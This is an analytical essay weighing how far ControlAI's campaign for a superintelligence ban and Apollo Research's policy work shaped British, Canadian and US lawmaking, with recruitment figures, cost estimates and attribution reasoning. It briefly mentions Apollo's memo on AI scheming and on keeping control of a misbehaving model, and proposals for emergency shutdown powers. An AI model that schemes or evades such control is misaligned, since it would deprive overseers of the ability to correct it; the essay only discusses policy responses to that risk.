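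The lawmakers signed a statement that is milder than a call for a ban. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and says superintelligent systems would compromise national security. It calls on the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A Labour MP could sign it just to support her own party's promise. Signing still puts a lawmaker on record, and the next person ControlAI approaches can see who has signed.

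Public declarations are harder to get. ControlAI counts a speech, article or interview only if it explicitly refers to extinction risk or preventing superintelligence and ControlAI had already briefed the speaker. When it had 120 British signatories, it had 21 such declarations. This definition excludes speeches about job losses. But speakers may have had other reasons for making these declarations, so it's unclear how many ControlAI brought about.

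### Is that fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its recruitment was among the fastest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed all this and invited criticism.

| Campaign | Supporters | Length | Average per month |
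|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all British legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 5.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | about 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Friends of the Earth, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

How ControlAI compares with other campaigns depends on which supporters are counted. Roughly half of its 93 Westminster supporters are MPs, so it recruited about three MPs a month, fewer than half as many as the People's Pledge. lgonza also puts ControlAI's reach at 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians. This implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of Westminster alone, but the 125 signatories include members of devolved legislatures. Counting only Westminster supporters gives about 6.6 per cent.

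The other campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Many Conservative MPs already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began, and climate change was a familiar subject long before Zero Hour. ControlAI had about three people and was asking about something most lawmakers had never heard of. Its speed is still impressive after these corrections.

How quickly a campaign collects names is a poor guide to whether it leads to a law, though. Friends of the Earth asked MPs to sign a motion, which commits them to almost nothing, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. Friends of the Earth also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. In the comparison, Zero Hour has 246 supporters for a specific bill but no law.

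### What followed in Parliament

ControlAI says in its publications that it "sparked", "catalyzed" or "led to" two debates in the House of Lords. The peers who asked for those debates could say whether they would have done so without ControlAI, but nobody seems to have published interviews with them.

There is much better evidence of lawmakers adopting an organisation's wording. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, drafted with ControlAI's input. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven other MPs from three parties backed it. By October the bill was in the Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones had proposed a similar power with ControlAI's support, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The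 government has rejected the idea.

ControlAI then drafted a whole bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and announced it in *UK ASI Draft Bill* before any MP had introduced it. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The bill would ban the development and use of any AI system able to cause serious damage to national security by getting round or disabling the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The government would also have to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that someone could use to build such a system, and work towards an international ban.

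This is strong evidence by the standards of process tracing, because the draft came first and ControlAI's authorship was public. But Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law, and such bills hardly ever pass without government support. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government told journalists the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next debate on it for 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to go much further.

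More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September in support of the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The letter is a better sign of commitment than the earlier statement, since the signatories backed a ban that their government opposed or might oppose. It is less clear how much ControlAI contributed to it. The letter followed the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation, in early September, of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. ControlAI had collected its first 125 signatures before these events, so they can't explain that early support, but they could explain much of the sudden interest in a ban.

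The government has since changed its position, though not to the one ControlAI wanted. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs that ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could deal better with "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for instance by having organisations report near misses (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He didn't mention a ban or ControlAI, but ministers seldom credit campaigners, so the omission is weak evidence about whether ControlAI influenced the change.

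Burnham later said that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 year, and that he wanted the group to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027 (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). He plans to use the G20 as the lawmakers had asked, but he cited the government's own AI Security Institute as the source of his concern, and he wants human control over AI development rather than a ban. The G20 presidency was also the obvious place for a British prime minister to raise the subject. Judged by preference attainment, ControlAI got its topic onto the agenda but did not get the ban, the treaty or the shutdown power, which were its three main requests.

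### Abroad

In Canada, ControlAI's only local staff member, who had no earlier policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Parliamentary committees then held several hearings on AI risk. Miotti, Leahy and a colleague testified, as did researchers from other organisations. It is unusual for one small group to have three witnesses, which makes ControlAI's claim to have prompted the hearings more plausible, though the committee members would know best.

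The American evidence is weaker. ControlAI reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Miotti has written that ControlAI shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties, but he didn't claim that Sanders and Casar had used it (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). The two texts also seem to differ. ControlAI's draft would let other AI development continue, while Sanders and Casar also want a moratorium on AI development until safety rules exist. Sanders and Casar may have taken the idea from ControlAI and written something stronger, or reached it on their own.

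### The price of a ban

ControlAI says only that its budget is small. It has fewer than 15 staff, so its budget can't be close to the $50 million a year that its leaders are asking donors for. If three British staff cost $150,000 each a year, sixteen months of their work would cost $600,000, or about $4,800 per signature. This estimate leaves out advertising, managers and anyone else who helped.

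Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give a roughly 10 per cent chance of achieving an international ban, and $500 million about 30 per cent. They say they produced these numbers "mostly by gut feeling" after considering six barriers. For example, ControlAI would have to keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, and AI extinction risk would have to become one of the ten most prominent political issues in the US and two or three other major countries. Finally, the US and China would have to join a ban, or the countries behind it would have to be strong enough to deter everyone else.

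If the six were independent and equally likely, each would need a 68 per cent chance to give 10 per cent overall. At 50 per cent each, the total would be 1.6 per cent. They aren't independent, since a campaign that made the issue prominent would also find it easier to raise money, so the true figure could be higher than this calculation suggests. But 68 per cent seems generous for agreement between the US and China. One reader on the forum LessWrong asked why the larger budget's figure was 30 per cent rather than 3 or 0.3 (*$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*). Another replied that people there often use gut-level probabilities to show how confident they are. That is fair, but donors can't check such a number.

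lgonza concludes that ControlAI's outreach is among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that ControlAI recruits lawmakers cheaply. How much a signature reduces the risk of extinction is a separate question, and a much larger one.

### Apollo and Section 1533

Apollo Research makes a more modest claim about the US defence authorisation act for 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy, which was enacted in December 2025. Section 1533 orders the Department of War to set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses or may buy. Apollo wrote in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) that the section "closely reflects" a priority of the government's AI Action Plan "as well as one of our current policy and research focus areas".

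Apollo then described the memo on scheming that it had written for the department earlier that year. A reader could easily get the impression that Apollo had caused the section, though the company didn't say so. The memo recommended testing models before buying them, checking whether people could keep control of a model that misbehaved, and comparing the results with acceptable failure rates that the department had set in advance.

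The AI Action Plan could explain the whole match between Apollo's memo and the law. The plan directed the department to improve its framework for responsible AI, Congress wrote a section on assessing models, and Apollo wrote its memo to help officials carry out the plan. The memo and the law would match even if nobody in Congress had read the memo. Apollo had also framed its memo around existing defence principles, which made a match more likely. It chose the seven provisions from a very long law after the text was finished, so it was bound to find some that matched its interests.

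Suppose an observer starts by giving a 10 per cent chance that Apollo influenced the people who drafted the section. With the Action Plan in place, Congress might have had an 80 per cent chance of writing something like Section 1533 without Apollo's influence and an 85 per cent chance with it. Seeing the section should raise the observer's estimate to about 10.6 per cent. If the law had instead required scheming tests with failure rates set in advance, and such a requirement had a 2 per cent chance of appearing without Apollo's influence and a 30 per cent chance with it, the estimate would rise to about 62 per cent. The parts of Section 1533 that Apollo quoted are general and don't mention scheming.

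Apollo is best placed to settle the question. It could publish the date it first gave the memo to congressional staff, so researchers could check whether the section was already in an earlier draft. The staff could also say what they had read. This information wouldn't come out under the disclosure rules.

| Level | ControlAI | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Hundreds of briefings, advertising, a tool for writing to lawmakers | Memos, consultation responses, research papers |
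| Access | More than 130 British signatories; hearings in Canada | Meetings with officials in several governments; Senate testimony |
| Adopted wording | A bill and an amendment from a backbench MP; nothing from the government | Section 1533 agrees with its views; no public evidence that it shaped the text |
| Enforced rules | None | None that anyone has traced to Apollo |
| Reduced risk | A forecast | Not measured |

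ControlAI's result is better documented, while the subject Apollo works on appears in a law. Neither organization has shown that its policy work has changed how any AI developer behaves. Apollo's evaluations may have changed how developers train or release models, but that would be a result of its business, not its policy work.

### Could policy work do harm?

A count of signatures doesn't show how many lawmakers a briefing put off. About half of those ControlAI briefed didn't sign, and nobody has published what they thought afterwards. Some may have been too busy. Others may now be less willing to meet AI safety groups, as Conjecture's critics feared in 2023. This would be hard to detect, because officials rarely tell campaigners that they have stopped listening.

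Others worried about AI risk have accused ControlAI's leaders of deception and "strategic conflation." Miotti replied that they had spoken openly about extinction for years, listed testimony and articles going back to 2023, and asked his accusers for sources. This evidence counters the charge that the group hid its real concern, though ControlAI did spend part of its first year on a campaign against deepfakes, which its leaders call sincere. They have since decided to work only on extinction, arguing that vague public dislike of AI is "sometimes actively harmful" because it leads to weak, unfocused rules.

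A demand for a ban could also help or hurt more moderate proposals. Ministers who refuse a ban may feel that offering near-miss reports is enough. Or the demand may make such reports look like a sensible compromise when they would otherwise have seemed excessive. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect and have found examples of both kinds. Narayan's statement came a month after the letter to Burnham. That timing is consistent with either effect, and also with a government responding mainly to the summer's incidents.

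Commercial interests can discredit a warning even when the person giving it has nothing to sell. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that some people see talk of an AI apocalypse as more industry hype, and TechRadar linked the British "kill switch" proposals to "fear-based marketing" by OpenAI's chief executive. ControlAI wants to stop what OpenAI is building, but it still faces the suspicion that OpenAI's marketing creates. Apollo is more exposed to that suspicion because the Department of War could become a customer for its tests. If Apollo proved that it had written Section 1533, its opponents could also make the argument against it that Pirate Wires made about Gray Swan.

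### Do dual-track companies do better?

No study compares dual-track companies with pure advocacy groups or with companies that stay out of politics. Comparing ControlAI with Apollo is no substitute for such a study, because ControlAI wants a ban and Apollo wants better testing. A legislator can easily support better testing, but a ban would stop some of the world's richest companies from doing what they have told investors they will do.

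Conjecture and ControlAI offer something closer to a comparison, since some of the same people campaigned first from a company and later from a non-profit. Leahy's campaigning at Conjecture won him publicity and a summit invitation. The signatures, the amendment and the bill all came after ControlAI had become the main organisation for the campaign and stopped working on other issues. This suggests that founders don't need a company to reach lawmakers. But ControlAI also changed its method at the end of 2024, hired new staff and benefited from growing public concern about AI.

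Apollo, which takes fees from developers, and METR, which refuses them, each sent a witness to the Senate hearing in September 2026. On that occasion, at least, the fees didn't keep Apollo out, and METR had the technical standing to be invited without taking them. Researchers could test this further by comparing how often officials invited Apollo before and after it changed from a non-profit to a company in January 2026.

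Large AI companies have far more access than any of these groups. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to publish, so these counts overstate the difference in overall access. But ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time, and they don't support Sobel's bill.

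Researchers could run a fairer comparison using the public replies to NIST's 2023 call for advice on AI, in which companies, advocacy groups and dual-track organisations answered the same questions by the same deadline. They could list every request and check which ones appear in NIST's later guidance, giving extra weight to requests made by only one kind of organisation, since NIST was less likely to have got those from somebody else.
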